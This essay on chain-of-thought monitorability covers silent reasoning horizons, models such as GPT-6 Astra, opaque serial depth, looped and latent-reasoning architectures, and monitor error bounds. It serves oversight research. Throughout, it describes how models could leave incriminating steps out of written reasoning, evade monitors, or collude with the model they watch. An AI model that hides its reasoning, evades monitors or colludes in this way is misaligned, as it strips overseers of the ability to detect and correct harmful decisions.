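The experiments leave a larger gap in the argument from choices, because they include no model that became hard to monitor by outgrowing the need to write. The compressed model lost 19 percentage points on AIME when it wrote less, so it still needed the text. A model that could solve the same problems silently would gain less from writing, and a reward for predictable output might lead it to announce its answer briefly instead of writing out the steps. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues acknowledge in the earlier paper that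 introduced the objective, *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, that in the limit the reasoning could simply copy the output, though they did not see this happen. For some decisions, however, a short announcement would give an overseer enough information.

### Whether developers would pay for it

A method that makes reasoning readable does little good if companies won't use it. In the compression experiments, the drawback was longer text. In the test where the median chain of thought had fallen to 230 tokens, the repaired model wrote 311, which is 35% more but still less than half the original length. That seems a small increase for the recovery on the science questions. The tradeoff looks worse on the mathematics, where the model lost over a quarter of its savings in length and regained about a quarter of the lost monitorability.

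Davies and Bearman argue that each company may hesitate to make such sacrifices without assurance that its rivals will make them too. They point out that OpenAI released Astra despite heavy public criticism, while acknowledging that it was harder to monitor than earlier models, so concern for reputation may not be enough. OpenAI then released GPT-6.2 Astra, which was even better at evading monitors in some tests. Zvi Mowshowitz sees no sign that the company has a plan to fix this.

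OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) offers some contrary evidence. It reports that the company now evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment, and that it held back GPT-6.1 Astra when the model needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. OpenAI has therefore accepted delay for safety, but it has not shown that it would accept a weaker or more expensive model to keep reasoning readable.

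A company might also give up readability to make a model safer. Korbak and colleagues think that training directly on a model's reasoning could conceivably improve its behaviour enough to justify a small loss of monitorability.

If every leading developer faces the same competition and responds in the same way, the argument from choices and the argument from capability predict the same outcome, but they still imply different remedies. An agreement among companies or a legal requirement could change developers' incentives, but it could do little about a loss of readability that comes with capability itself, unless it limited capability.

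### What a single pass cannot do

The more hopeful argument starts from a limit on silent reasoning. Korbak and colleagues claim that hard tasks require written reasoning. They base this claim partly on a theorem comparing transformers with Boolean circuits, from *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024).

A Boolean circuit is a network of simple gates, such as AND, OR and NOT, that takes in ones and zeros and produces an answer. Its size is the number of gates. Its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the answer, which is also the number of steps that must happen one after another. A shallow circuit with many gates can do many operations at once but only a few in sequence.

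Li and colleagues proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and no written steps can solve only problems that shallow circuits can solve. These circuits can add gates as the input gets longer, up to a fixed power of its length, but they can't get deeper. If the transformer's numbers have a fixed precision, the problems belong to a class called AC⁰. With somewhat more precise numbers, they belong to TC⁰, whose circuits can also use gates that take a majority vote.

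Written steps remove this limit. A transformer that writes T steps can compute anything a circuit with T gates can, however deep the circuit. In the proof, the transformer computes one gate at a time. It looks up the two earlier values the gate needs, calculates the result and writes it as the next token. That token becomes input to the next pass, which can use all the model's layers again.

A few written steps do not let a transformer solve more than shallow circuits can. Suppose each written token is a one or a zero and the input has about a million tokens. There are only about a million possible texts of twenty tokens, and a shallow circuit can try them all in parallel and pick the consistent one. The same limit holds whenever the number of written steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, so the text has to grow faster than that for the transformer to solve more.

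Li and colleagues illustrate the limit with a list of instructions for rearranging five objects. The obvious way to find the final arrangement is to apply the instructions one by one. Under a standard but unproven assumption of complexity theory, no transformer of fixed depth can find it for lists of every length without writing out intermediate steps. Their small transformers solved the problem with written steps but mostly did no better than chance without them.

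The hopeful argument is that this will also hold for increasingly capable models. However much a model can do in one pass, people will give it tasks that need more sequential steps, and the rest of the work has to go through the text. *Monitoring Monitorability* finds that longer chains of thought are typically easier to monitor, so more text should help overseers.

But the theorem concerns what happens as problems grow without limit while the network stays the same, so it does not give the length at which a particular model must start writing. Any single task has a finite length, and a deep enough network may be able to do all of it silently. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, measured how many moves small transformers could follow without a chain of thought on a similar problem with 60 possible end states. They could follow about 8 moves with two layers, 30 with four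 layers and 110 with eight. Doubling the layers roughly quadrupled the number of moves, so modest increases in depth can add many silent steps.

Those transformers had trained only on this problem. When He and colleagues described it in words to Qwen3-32B, a much larger general-purpose model, it got 62% right at four moves with its full chain of thought. Without one, it never got more than 3%, compared with 1.7% for guessing. The theorem describes what a network could compute with some setting of its weights, but a real model may have learned to do much less. A dangerous plan within the theoretical limit may still be too hard for a model to work out without writing down its reasoning, especially if the plan is unfamiliar.

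Results on ordinary mathematics fit parts of both arguments. He and colleagues erased the chains of thought of four open models, with 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, on the MATH-500 test. The models still answered 13% to 33% of the problems correctly, and the largest did best. With the text, every model scored 52 to 60 percentage points higher, so larger models needed it for about as many problems as smaller ones did. But the share of correct answers that depended on the text was at least 80% for a model scoring 13% without it, compared with at most 65% for one scoring 33%. The test also has a maximum score, so it can't show how much more text the larger models would need on harder problems.

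The theorem also does not guarantee that people can read the text. Harder tasks do not necessarily produce more informative reasoning, and *Monitorability as a Free Gift* finds lower monitorability on them. Longer reasoning may well help a monitor when the task stays the same, but that does not show whether it helps when the task also gets harder. Korbak and colleagues leave open whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning.

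### Capable models as readers

Long chains of thought are useful to overseers only if something can follow them, and a simple monitor is not enough. As He and colleagues point out, a monitor that judges each step in a single pass has the same limits as a model without a chain of thought. If the text leaves out a long run of dependent steps, that monitor cannot check what comes next without redoing the missing work. A monitor that can reason at length could redo it. This is one reason to expect that the progress that lets models skip steps will also produce better monitors.

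Anwar and colleagues, in their earlier paper, divide a monitor's possible errors into two parts. The monitor may misunderstand the reasoning and so expect the wrong output, which they call the information gap. Or it may know what the output will be but fail to recognize that it is harmful, which they call elicitation error. If G and E are the sizes of the two errors, they prove that

loss of accuracy compared with a perfect monitor ≤ √(2(G + E))

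For example, if G is 0.06 and E is 0.02, the monitor could be up to 40 percentage points less accurate than a perfect one. Reducing G to zero would lower that limit to 20 points.

Korbak and colleagues expect elicitation error to dominate for now, because models are not yet good at hidden codes and many monitors fail in simpler ways, such as being distracted by a misleading justification or following instructions planted in the text. More capable monitors might make fewer of these mistakes. Korbak and colleagues also suggest having monitors reason before giving a verdict, letting them question the model they are watching, and training them against a model that tries to hide its misbehaviour.

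Capable models might also help people with reasoning they cannot follow themselves. A model could define an unfamiliar concept, summarize a very long transcript or answer questions about why another model took a certain step, and a person would need to understand only the explanation. The model that produced the reasoning may be the best one to explain it. If a model monitors its own reasoning, G is zero by definition, because the monitor and the model predict the same output. Anwar and colleagues use this to explain an earlier experiment in which the best monitor for a model trained to hide messages in its reasoning was that same model.

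The obvious objection is that the explainer must be trustworthy, since a model that wants to hide something is a poor choice to report on it, however well it understands the reasoning. If the monitor knows that the output is harmful but reports that it is safe, the mistake counts as elicitation error, the term that self-monitoring does not change. Davies and Bearman list collusion between a monitor and the model it watches among documented failures.

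Using a weaker, older model as the monitor may reduce this risk, since people have had longer to study it and it may be less able to deceive them. Much of the early work on monitoring used less capable models. But as the capability gap between the monitor and the new model widens, the monitor is likely to understand less of the new model's reasoning.

When one model explains another's reasoning, people can check some of its explanations without having to trust it. They can ask the explainer to predict what the other model will do next, or what it would do if part of its reasoning were different, and then run the other model to find out. If the predictions are repeatedly wrong, the explainer does not understand the reasoning. Accurate predictions show that it does, but they don't show that it is honest, because it could predict accurately in thousands of ordinary cases and still mislead people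 in the few that matter.

Better readers also have to keep up with the models they read. Bensinger (2026), in *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*, reports that Pachocki told reporters at the launch that understanding what models can do gets harder as they become more capable, and that progress in intelligence does not guarantee progress in alignment. Since OpenAI can use strong models as monitors, his remarks are some evidence that better readers have not been enough so far. They do not show that better readers could never be enough, because companies have put far more effort into making models capable than into making them good at explaining one another.

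### Where the arguments part

The three arguments agree on much of how language models work. They part on questions of fact:

1. How quickly does silent capability grow compared with the length of the tasks people give to models? If silent capability grows faster, the text will carry a shrinking share of the steps. If tasks grow much faster, overseers will at least have more to read.
2. Did greater capability cause the recent decline in monitorability, or did particular decisions about architecture and training? A developer that reached the same capability with different methods and kept its model's reasoning readable would be strong evidence for the argument from choices.
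3. Can training get a leading model to write down reasoning that it could do silently, and at what price? The repair experiments cover only weaker models with artificial faults.
4. Does the reasoning that models still write reflect what determines their actions? A long text helps the hopeful argument only if it does.
5. Do readers, including tools that translate activations, improve as fast as the models they read, and can people check their explanations without trusting them?
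6. How many dependent steps does a harmful decision need? If a model can decide to deceive its overseers within one forward pass, longer tasks will not force that decision into the text. If it also has to plan how to avoid detection over many steps, some of the plan may have to appear there.

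## How much models can do without writing it down

The prediction that capable models will stop writing out their reasoning depends on them being able to do more and more of it without writing it down. Researchers measure this ability by testing which problems a model can solve when it is not allowed to write a chain of thought. They have found a large jump between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, but its size depends heavily on the method. It is unclear whether the ability is growing faster than the demands of the tasks people give to models.

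### Turning scores into minutes

A score of 77% on competition mathematics is hard to compare with a score of 55% on visual puzzles. To put them on one scale, researchers estimate how long each problem takes a skilled person, make the model answer without writing anything first, and find the problem length at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a silent time horizon of 30 minutes solves about half of the problems that take a skilled person 30 minutes. The horizon measures how difficult the problems are, not how long the model takes.

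The strictest tests ask for an answer of a single token, because a longer answer could hold some of the working. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, a post on the forum LessWrong ("CoT" is short for chain of thought), uses 31 tests of this kind and six others that call for longer output, such as code. Its authors correct each score for lucky guesses. On questions with four options, for instance, a raw score of 70% counts as 60%, since guessing alone would give 25%. They then fit a curve that can be written as

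p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ˢ)

Here p is the chance of success on a problem that takes a person time t, h is the horizon, and s is how steeply success falls as problems get longer. When t equals h, p is one half for any s.

One of their fits for Astra gives a horizon of 18.7 minutes and an s of 0.554, which is a shallow slope. On that curve, Astra fails one in five problems that take a person a minute and a half, yet solves about one in four that take two hours. An overseer therefore can't assume that silent reasoning is possible below the horizon and impossible above it. The problems a model can solve silently are much shorter than the horizon if it has to be right nearly every time, and longer if it can make many attempts.

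### Astra's jump

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Astra on mathematics competition problems before the model's release. According to OpenAI's system card for Astra, its silent horizon in these tests was 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is an 8.6-fold increase, or slightly more than three doublings.

Nobody seems to have forecast an increase of this size. The LessWrong post *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* cites an earlier forecast by the same researchers, who had built their tests into a suite called Think Fast and extrapolated from models released between 2019 and April 2026. Their median prediction was that silent horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028, and they estimated 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Going from 7 minutes to 30 in two or three years takes about 2.1 doublings, or one every 11 to 17 months. At that rate, three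 doublings should have taken roughly three to four and a half years. Even if the horizon had doubled between Sol and Astra, Astra would have reached only about 7 minutes.

AISI warns that contamination may have inflated its figure. A test is contaminated when its problems, or close copies of them, were in the model's training data, so the model may remember an answer instead of working it out. This is a particular worry when the model writes nothing, because there is no written working to check for whether it remembered the answer. AISI also had limited time for testing and could not complete any tests in which Astra worked as an agent.

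The LessWrong post gives some independent support. On the post's own 897 competition problems, Astra got 77% right without a chain of thought, compared with 39% for GPT-5.5. Resampling the data gave a median horizon of 24 minutes on these problems, with a 95% interval of 17 to 41 minutes. But competition problems circulate widely, so contamination could have affected both estimates.

Astra's gains on other kinds of problem are harder to explain by memory. In one test, the model follows a chain of look-ups in which each result gives the location of the next. GPT-5.5 scored 63%, while Astra made no mistakes, even on chains of ten. Testers can generate new chains, so Astra is unlikely to have memorised the answers, though practice on similar problems in training may have helped. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few coloured grids, the score rose from 1%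 to 55%.

The argument from capability is about how many dependent steps a model can take before it has to write a result down. The look-up test also comes closer to measuring this than human minutes do. Human minutes are a poor measure because a person may spend half an hour on a problem that needs a lot of searching but only a few steps in a row. In the earlier illustration, a model wrote down one result for every k steps. For very simple steps, Astra could evidently manage a k of at least 10.

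Astra improved little or not at all on some tests. Its score rose only from 25% to 31% on sudoku and from 14% to 24% on crosswords, and it was no better than GPT-5.5 at decoding hidden messages. Across all 37 tests, the average gain was 19.5 percentage points and the median gain was 12. Because Astra's silent capability is uneven across tasks, its horizon on mathematics is weak evidence of how well it could silently plan something unfamiliar.

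### Why one number is hard to give

Combining the tests into a single horizon is difficult because Astra does too well on many of them. It scored at least 98% on ten of the 37 tests, compared with four for GPT-5.5. If a model solves nearly everything in a test, the test doesn't show where the model would begin to fail. Several workarounds gave very different results.

| Method | Astra's silent horizon |
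|---|---|
| The 31 short-answer tests as they stand | 2.5 hours |
| The same tests plus ten imaginary ones that Astra fails completely | 18.7 minutes |
| The same tests without those that Astra saturates | 9.2 minutes |
| AISI's competition mathematics | 30.9 minutes |

The 2.5-hour figure is too uncertain to be useful, because resampling the data gave an interval from 13 minutes to far beyond the longest problem in the suite. To get a better estimate, the researchers added ten hypothetical tests, with problems that take a person between 2 and 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would solve none of them. Their reason is that Astra already does badly on some short problems, including sudoku, so a suite with longer versions of such puzzles would have included scores of zero. When they varied the number and length of the hypothetical tests, the median estimate ranged from 13 minutes to 1.6 hours.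 They settled on a range of 8 minutes to an hour and think the true value is probably between 15 and 40 minutes.

A reader objected in a comment on the post that nothing in the data justifies the zeros. He would not be surprised if Astra solved 60% of problems that take a person two to four hours, and he thinks the results support only a horizon "somewhere north of 8 minutes". He seems to be right about the upper end of the range, which comes almost entirely from the assumption. The lower end is better supported, and even 8 minutes is well above the earlier measurement of 3.0 minutes for GPT-5.5, though that measurement had a wide interval, from under a minute to about an hour.

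Taken individually, sixteen of the tests give a usable horizon for Astra, ranging from 15 seconds on KenKen, an arithmetic puzzle, to 2.6 hours on a test of spotting sabotage from an agent's actions. A note in the post's appendix puts the middle of this range at two to three minutes (the listed values give about four) and suggests comparing that with GPT-5.5's 3.0 minutes. That comparison shows hardly any jump, but it must understate the change because it leaves out every test that Astra saturates, including several on which Astra improved most.

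### Room to compute without words

The result also depends on how much meaningless text is added to the prompt. One experiment in the LessWrong post added the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on to the end of the prompt and again had Astra answer at once. The numbers contain no information about the problem, but adding 100 of them raised Astra's score on competition mathematics by 9.5 percentage points. Adding 500 raised it by 12.4 points, from 77.1% to 89.5%, which removed more than half of its errors. Adding 1,000 gave about the same gain as 500.

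Filler tokens probably help because the network computes something at every position in the text, so more tokens let it do more work in parallel. They don't let it take a longer series of steps that each depend on the last, which would still require it to write new tokens. This would explain why filler helps on some problems and not on others. On GPQA-Diamond's science questions, 500 filler numbers raised the score by 3.7 points. On a test of strategic scheming with numerical answers, ten numbers lowered the score by 14 points, perhaps because they distracted the model.

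An agent's context usually contains a lot of text, such as code, documents and tool output. If ordinary text helps in the same way as counting, tests with short prompts underestimate what an agent can do without writing out its reasoning. This is still a guess, because the experiment used only numbers.

### Perplexity and the silent part of progress

According to the argument from capability, models gain silent steps because they get better at predicting text. The usual measure of prediction is perplexity, the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities that a model gives to the tokens that actually come next. If a model gives the next two tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, its perplexity is √(2 × 8) = 4, as though it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time.

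Later in 2026, Pachocki published OpenAI's internal measurements in an essay, *Perplexity and Intelligence*. OpenAI took them on base models, which have only been through pretraining, using a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. The results are logarithms of perplexity, so lower is better. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* gives values of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent milestone.

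These differences are small for each token, but they multiply over a passage. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual for this measure, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 means that the typical probability of the right token rose from about 40% to about 47%. Over 100 tokens, the better model assigns the actual text about three million times the probability that GPT-4 did.

The timing of the changes in perplexity is more informative than the values. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that perplexity changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which are almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress in those years came mostly from later training and from switching to models that reason in text. Perplexity began to fall again with GPT-5.3 and was much lower by GPT-6.2.

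For almost three years, OpenAI's models improved mainly by writing more, which gave overseers more to read. In 2026 pretraining began to contribute again, and silent capability jumped. This sequence is what we would expect if better prediction is what lets a model skip steps, as in the argument from capability. But the earlier years show that models can become much more capable for years without this mechanism having much effect.

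One reason to expect the two measures to be related is that neither a perplexity test nor a test of silent capability lets a model make notes. According to Mint's *Explained*, Pachocki acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases what a model can do but does not lower its perplexity. That is a drawback in a general measure of intelligence, but it makes perplexity a reasonable indicator of the part of intelligence that needs no writing.

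But nobody can convert one measure into the other. Most tokens require no reasoning to predict, so a model could improve its average by learning more facts or more of the habits of OpenAI's programmers. Perplexity also cannot fall below some unknown level, because text is never fully predictable. Pachocki expects smaller gains to correspond to larger leaps in intelligence as models approach that level.

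Comparisons between models can also mislead. Lambert notes in *Perplexity of a probability distribution* that changing the vocabulary alone can lower perplexity. OpenAI changed its vocabulary between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the published figures may not correct for this. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the whole graph is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but concedes it is possible, since OpenAI admits that its code sample is small. If the flat stretch is an artefact, the two phases largely disappear.

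### OpenAI's own study of the causes

OpenAI's November 2026 study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, cited earlier as evidence for the argument from capability, covers the company's models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. It supplements monitors' verdicts with two proxies, silent capability and controllability. A model that scored high on both could in principle leave incriminating steps out of its written reasoning and control how the rest looked.

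The study's link between perplexity and silent reasoning supports the argument's first premise. But according to Инк, its researchers attribute the loss of transparency to architecture, training methods and the wish to save computing power, as well as to capability. Developers decide these first three, so the study supports the argument from choices at least as much as the argument from capability, though the four influences may not be equally strong.

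Its finding on architecture seems to conflict with what OpenAI had said two months earlier, when Astra came out. The Stack reported that the company was confident that changes to the model's architecture had not caused the drop in monitorability. The two statements could both be true, because architecture might matter across the whole series from GPT-5 onwards without explaining the last and largest step.

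In December 2025, OpenAI found that reinforcement learning at the scale then in use did not seem to reduce monitorability meaningfully. In a separate study of controllability, OpenAI found that larger models had more control over their chains of thought, but that this control declined with more post-training and longer reasoning. A developer that made its models larger and also trained them longer with reinforcement learning would therefore be pushing controllability in opposite directions. Yet Astra's controllability is far higher than that of earlier OpenAI models, so either pretraining has become the stronger influence or something in post-training has changed.

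The researchers treat both proxies as indirect signs of risk because, in some trials, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading a monitor. An ability to alter the chain of thought is also not evidence that a model intends to deceive anyone.

The same caution applies to silent reasoning ability, because a model that can skip steps may still write them down. Astra does seem to leave some out. In one of OpenAI's sabotage tests, it wrote fewer reasoning tokens than Sol at every matching reasoning-effort setting except the one with no reasoning. In its summary of the tests in which nobody prompted Astra to hide anything, OpenAI concludes that Astra has both less need and less inclination to put its reasoning into words, but gives no figure for how much each contributes to the change.

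### Silent capability against longer tasks

The hopeful argument can hold even if silent capability grows, as long as the tasks people give models grow faster. If a task takes a person time L and the model's silent horizon is S, then by a crude estimate the model must divide the task into L/S stretches. Overseers need to know whether this ratio is rising or falling.

The advantage of models that reason in writing over those that do not was probably growing until about the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many benchmarks into one index of capability, finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason before answering. Written reasoning therefore seems to have more than doubled the pace of improvement.

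That comparison is only a loose measure of what models can do silently. A model of the second kind may still write out its working as part of its answer, which the tests described above forbid. Developers may also have stopped putting their best pretraining into such models. Astra is a reasoning model, so it doesn't count toward the slower trend, however much it can do silently.

The success rates given earlier for OpenAI's own research agents allow a rough estimate of how much the length of tasks they can complete grew during 2026. If the two groups of tasks typically take a person three and six hours, the same kind of curve as before suggests that the agents succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person about 54 minutes in March and about 2.4 hours later in the year. That is a 2.6-fold increase, compared with an 8.6-fold increase in AISI's figures for silent mathematics from Sol to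 Astra.

If both numbers were right and measured the same thing, L/S would have fallen by more than two thirds. But they measure different things, because the agents spend hours doing research with tools, while AISI's problems come from mathematics competitions. OpenAI's staff may also have changed which tasks they give the agents, and contamination may have inflated AISI's number. The curve would fit exactly even if it were the wrong one, because there are only two success rates for each date. Even so, the calculation shows that nobody can assume tasks are still outgrowing silent capability, as they probably were before 2026.

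The task length at which the agents succeed half the time is still almost five times Astra's silent horizon in mathematics. Some of the reasoning for tasks that long probably has to appear in text. For another test, OpenAI easily found mathematics problems that require Astra to produce between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens of output.

### Results that would change the picture

The easiest useful experiment would be to repeat AISI's measurement on unpublished mathematics problems. If Astra's horizon fell to about Sol's 3.6 minutes, most of the apparent jump in mathematics would have come from memory, and the argument from capability would lose its most striking evidence. A result near 30 minutes would leave the jump unexplained.

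Better prediction is only one possible explanation, since Astra differs from its predecessors in many ways. A developer could test it by taking several base models that share an architecture but differ in perplexity, giving them the same later training, and measuring what each can do without writing out its reasoning. If the explanation is right, the silent horizon should lengthen steadily as perplexity falls. The explanation would be doubtful if the horizon hardly changed, or if another company's model predicted text as well as Astra's base model but could do little without writing. Comparing models across companies would require a common sample of text and a measure that does not depend on vocabulary, such as average uncertainty per character.

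To find out whether tasks are getting harder faster than models are getting better at doing them silently, researchers would have to test the same models on the same problems with and without a chain of thought, and include problems long enough that even the best model fails many of them. Each new model would then have two horizons on the same scale, one with writing and one without. If the horizon with writing grew at least as fast as the silent one, the hardest tasks a model can do would continue to require text, which would support the hopeful argument. If the silent horizon kept growing faster, as it may have done with Astra, the model would need to write less and less even on the hardest tasks it can do.

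None of these tests would measure how much reasoning a model leaves out when it is free to write. To measure that, researchers could give successive models problems they can solve silently, let them write without a length limit, and compare how fully they write out their steps. If a later model wrote out its steps as fully as earlier ones did, without being rewarded for it, silent capability could keep growing without making the reasoning harder to read. The second premise of the argument from capability would then be false for that model.

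## Whether architecture or capability is the cause

A model can gain silent capability from an architecture that allows more sequential steps between one written token and the next, or from training that teaches it to do more with the steps it already has. OpenAI's staff attribute the drop in Astra's monitorability to training, while several outside researchers suspect that the architecture contributed. The cause matters for oversight because a company might agree to build a shallower network but probably wouldn't agree to build a less intelligent one.

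### How many steps fit between two readable points

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures how much serial computation a model can do without passing through anything people can read. It represents a model's whole run as a graph. Each point is a simple operation on one or two numbers, such as addition, and an arrow leads from each operation to every later one that uses its result. When the model reads back a token it has written, an arrow leads from the end of one forward pass to the start of the next. Someone then marks the points that people can read. The opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path along the arrows that never passes through a marked point.

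The measure counts only the steps that must happen one after another, regardless of how many operations run in parallel at each step. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions, but a machine can add four pairs at once, then two pairs, then the last pair, so the depth is three. Adding n numbers this way has a depth of log₂ n, rounded up. Most of a layer's depth comes from sums like this over thousands of numbers.

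Two people might draw different graphs of the same network, so the definition uses the shallowest graph that computes the same function. It also limits the graph's size, because a table with the answer to every possible input would make any network look shallow. Redwood Research, which refined the definition in the autumn of 2026, allows up to 10²⁶ operations, each of which turns two 32-bit numbers into one. Finding the shallowest graph is usually impractical, so published figures are upper limits on the depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated by hand limits of 4,490 for the smallest of Google's Gemma 3 models and 11,662 for the largest.

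For an ordinary transformer, Redwood gives this approximation:

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

Here L is the number of layers, d is the length of the vector at each position, S is the number of tokens in the text, and the brackets mean rounding up. A hypothetical model might have 100 layers, vectors of 8,192 numbers and a text of 2²⁰ tokens, or about a million. Each layer would then contribute 4 × 13 + 20 + 17 = 89, for a total depth of 8,900. Making the text four times as long would add 200 to the depth, while doubling the number of layers would add 8,900.

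### Why the text has to descend from human language

The result depends heavily on which points someone marks as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest deciding this either by testing whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from what a point contains, or by looking at what training pushed that point to contain. Redwood bases its version on the second method and counts tokens as readable only under certain conditions.

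The model must first have learned to imitate material that people understand, which can include code and images as well as prose, because that training ties its words to their ordinary meanings. Training must also not add new symbols, because a symbol that never appeared in human writing has no ordinary meaning and will come to mean whatever helps the model earn its reward. This excludes abstract chain of thought, a method in which the model reasons in extra tokens that have no intended relation to any human language, even though these tokens are separate symbols that anyone can print out.

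A developer also may not use ordinary words to carry information unrelated to their meaning. Suppose a developer used a natural language autoencoder to turn a model's final activations into a long passage of English, then back into activations for the next step. If the passage were long enough to restore the activations almost perfectly, the model would in effect be passing vectors to itself. A reader would see English sentences whose meaning might have little to do with the reasoning.

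Redwood's conditions also count a chain of thought as readable even if it has drifted into shorthand during reinforcement learning or a developer has shortened it with a penalty on tokens. Redwood accepts this because it wants a figure that a company can calculate from the design alone, before training. Depth therefore limits how much reasoning a model can do between tokens, but it does not indicate how well people can follow the tokens.

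A model's depth also does not indicate how much of its capacity for unwritten reasoning it uses. Redwood mentions work from 2024 in which researchers trained a model to do several steps of its written reasoning in one forward pass. The model's depth stayed the same, but it wrote out less of its reasoning. OpenAI's staff believe the same change happened in Astra, though nobody set out to cause it.

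### Loops and thoughts without words

Recurrent depth lets a model do more computation before each token without adding layers. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* gives the example of a four-layer network that runs its second and third layers three times. The data pass through layers 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3 and 4, so the network does eight layers' worth of computation before producing a token. Geiping and colleagues described a research model of this kind in 2025.

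Continuous latent reasoning goes further by removing the text. In COCONUT, a research model that Hao and colleagues at Meta described in 2024, the network's final activations go back into the first layer as the next input, with no token in between. The model can do this many times before it writes anything.

If the 100-layer model runs a block of 40 layers four times and the other 60 once, each token takes 60 + 160 = 220 layer-steps. If the model instead keeps its 100 layers but passes activations from each step to the next, the longest unreadable path grows with every step. The table uses Redwood's approximation and, for simplicity, assumes 89 operations for every layer.

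| Design | Depth after 1 step of reasoning | After 1,000 steps | After 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 layers, writes text | 8,900 | 8,900 | 8,900 |
| 40 of the 100 layers run four times, writes text | 19,580 | 19,580 | 19,580 |
| 100 layers, passes on activations | 8,900 | 8.9 million | 89 million |

The looped model's depth is fixed at 2.2 times the original's, so it still has to write out any calculation longer than 220 layer-steps. A model that loops before each token can still write a chain of thought. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future...*, describes looped models as though their only readable output were the final answer, which fits a model like COCONUT but not one that loops before each token.

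Small details of a looped design can matter more than the number of loops. A transformer stores some results from each token so that later tokens can use them, and normally each layer reads only what the same layer stored. Geiping and colleagues also proposed letting different passes through the loop share these stored results. Redwood points out that an early pass at one token could then read what a late pass stored at the previous token, so depth would grow with the length of the text, as in the last row of the table.

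Developers have reasons both to loop layers and to limit the number of loops. Kahn reports that in some studies, looped models matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. But a repeated layer can only apply the same operations again, whereas a new layer also has room for new knowledge. Each extra loop also increases the computing power needed per token, so a model can write fewer tokens with the same total. Astral Codex Ten infers from this trade-off that OpenAI found it worthwhile to use a few loops but not a thousand.

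The last row of the table is less bad if tools can decode the activations. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say a tool might be able to translate COCONUT's wordless thoughts into words, but they assume for their calculation that nobody can read them. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, drafts a block of text all at once and then revises it repeatedly, passing both provisional words and vectors from one revision to the next. The later paper *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts the model's depth at 1.1 times that of a comparable Gemma 4 model if people can read what passes between revisions. If they can't, that depth is multiplied by roughly the number of revisions, which is usually 12 to 16 but can reach 48.

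Google's researchers argue that they can often tell what the vectors encode. Redwood considers this work worthwhile but expects such tools to become less effective as models get larger. Its own definition counts DiffusionGemma as deep no matter how well the tools work. A company using the looser definition could report a low depth because it had a working decoding tool, but it would have to revise the figure if the tool stopped working on its next model.

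### What OpenAI confirmed and denied

The Information, a technology publication, reported on 1 September 2026 that Astra used recurrent depth. A person familiar with Astra's development told the publication that the technique improved the model's performance but would make less of the thinking visible in Astra and similar models. The article said this was not necessarily a significant problem in Astra itself. Ryan Greenblatt nonetheless wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date" (quoted in Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*).

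Pachocki answered within hours that the depth of OpenAI's frontier models was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. His colleague Micah Carroll said it was false that OpenAI was using neuralese. Both statements are compatible with Astra having loops. According to Kahn, OpenAI's researchers said the company had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible, which amounts to confirming that the model uses loops. But Axios wrote that OpenAI disputed The Information's report, and more than a week after that report, *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026) still referred to "architecture rumors".

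Pachocki's figure calmed several of the critics, but outsiders know neither of the two depths he compared, because OpenAI has never published GPT-4's architecture. Redwood recommends that companies with secret designs report their models' depth as a multiple of the depth of a model whose architecture is public, which would avoid this problem.

GPT-4 is also the wrong baseline for explaining a drop that happened between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra. Redwood thinks it plausible that OpenAI's best models before Astra were about as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessor. If GPT-4 had 120 layers, Sol had 80 and Astra runs 240 layer-steps, then Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's but three times Sol's. Being within a factor of two of GPT-4 is equally consistent with Astra and Sol having the same depth.

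### Intelligence or something else

Korbak, who attributes the drop to greater intelligence, has ruled out both architecture and direct training pressure on the chain of thought. But he later added that Astra's control over its chain of thought rose during reinforcement learning, which had not happened with OpenAI's earlier models. A network's layers and loops do not normally change during reinforcement learning, so something about that stage of training must be involved. The model might still need a deeper network to learn such control. The finding also does not show how much of the loss of monitorability comes from better control and how much from silent reasoning.

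Mowshowitz argues that intelligence alone can't explain how far Astra departs from the trend. He would have expected Astra's general capabilities to give it a silent horizon of 5 to 9 minutes on AISI's mathematics problems, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. AISI measured about 31 minutes, three to six times what he expected. He calls the unexplained part "dark matter" and suspects that its causes include the loops and accidental pressure on the chain of thought.

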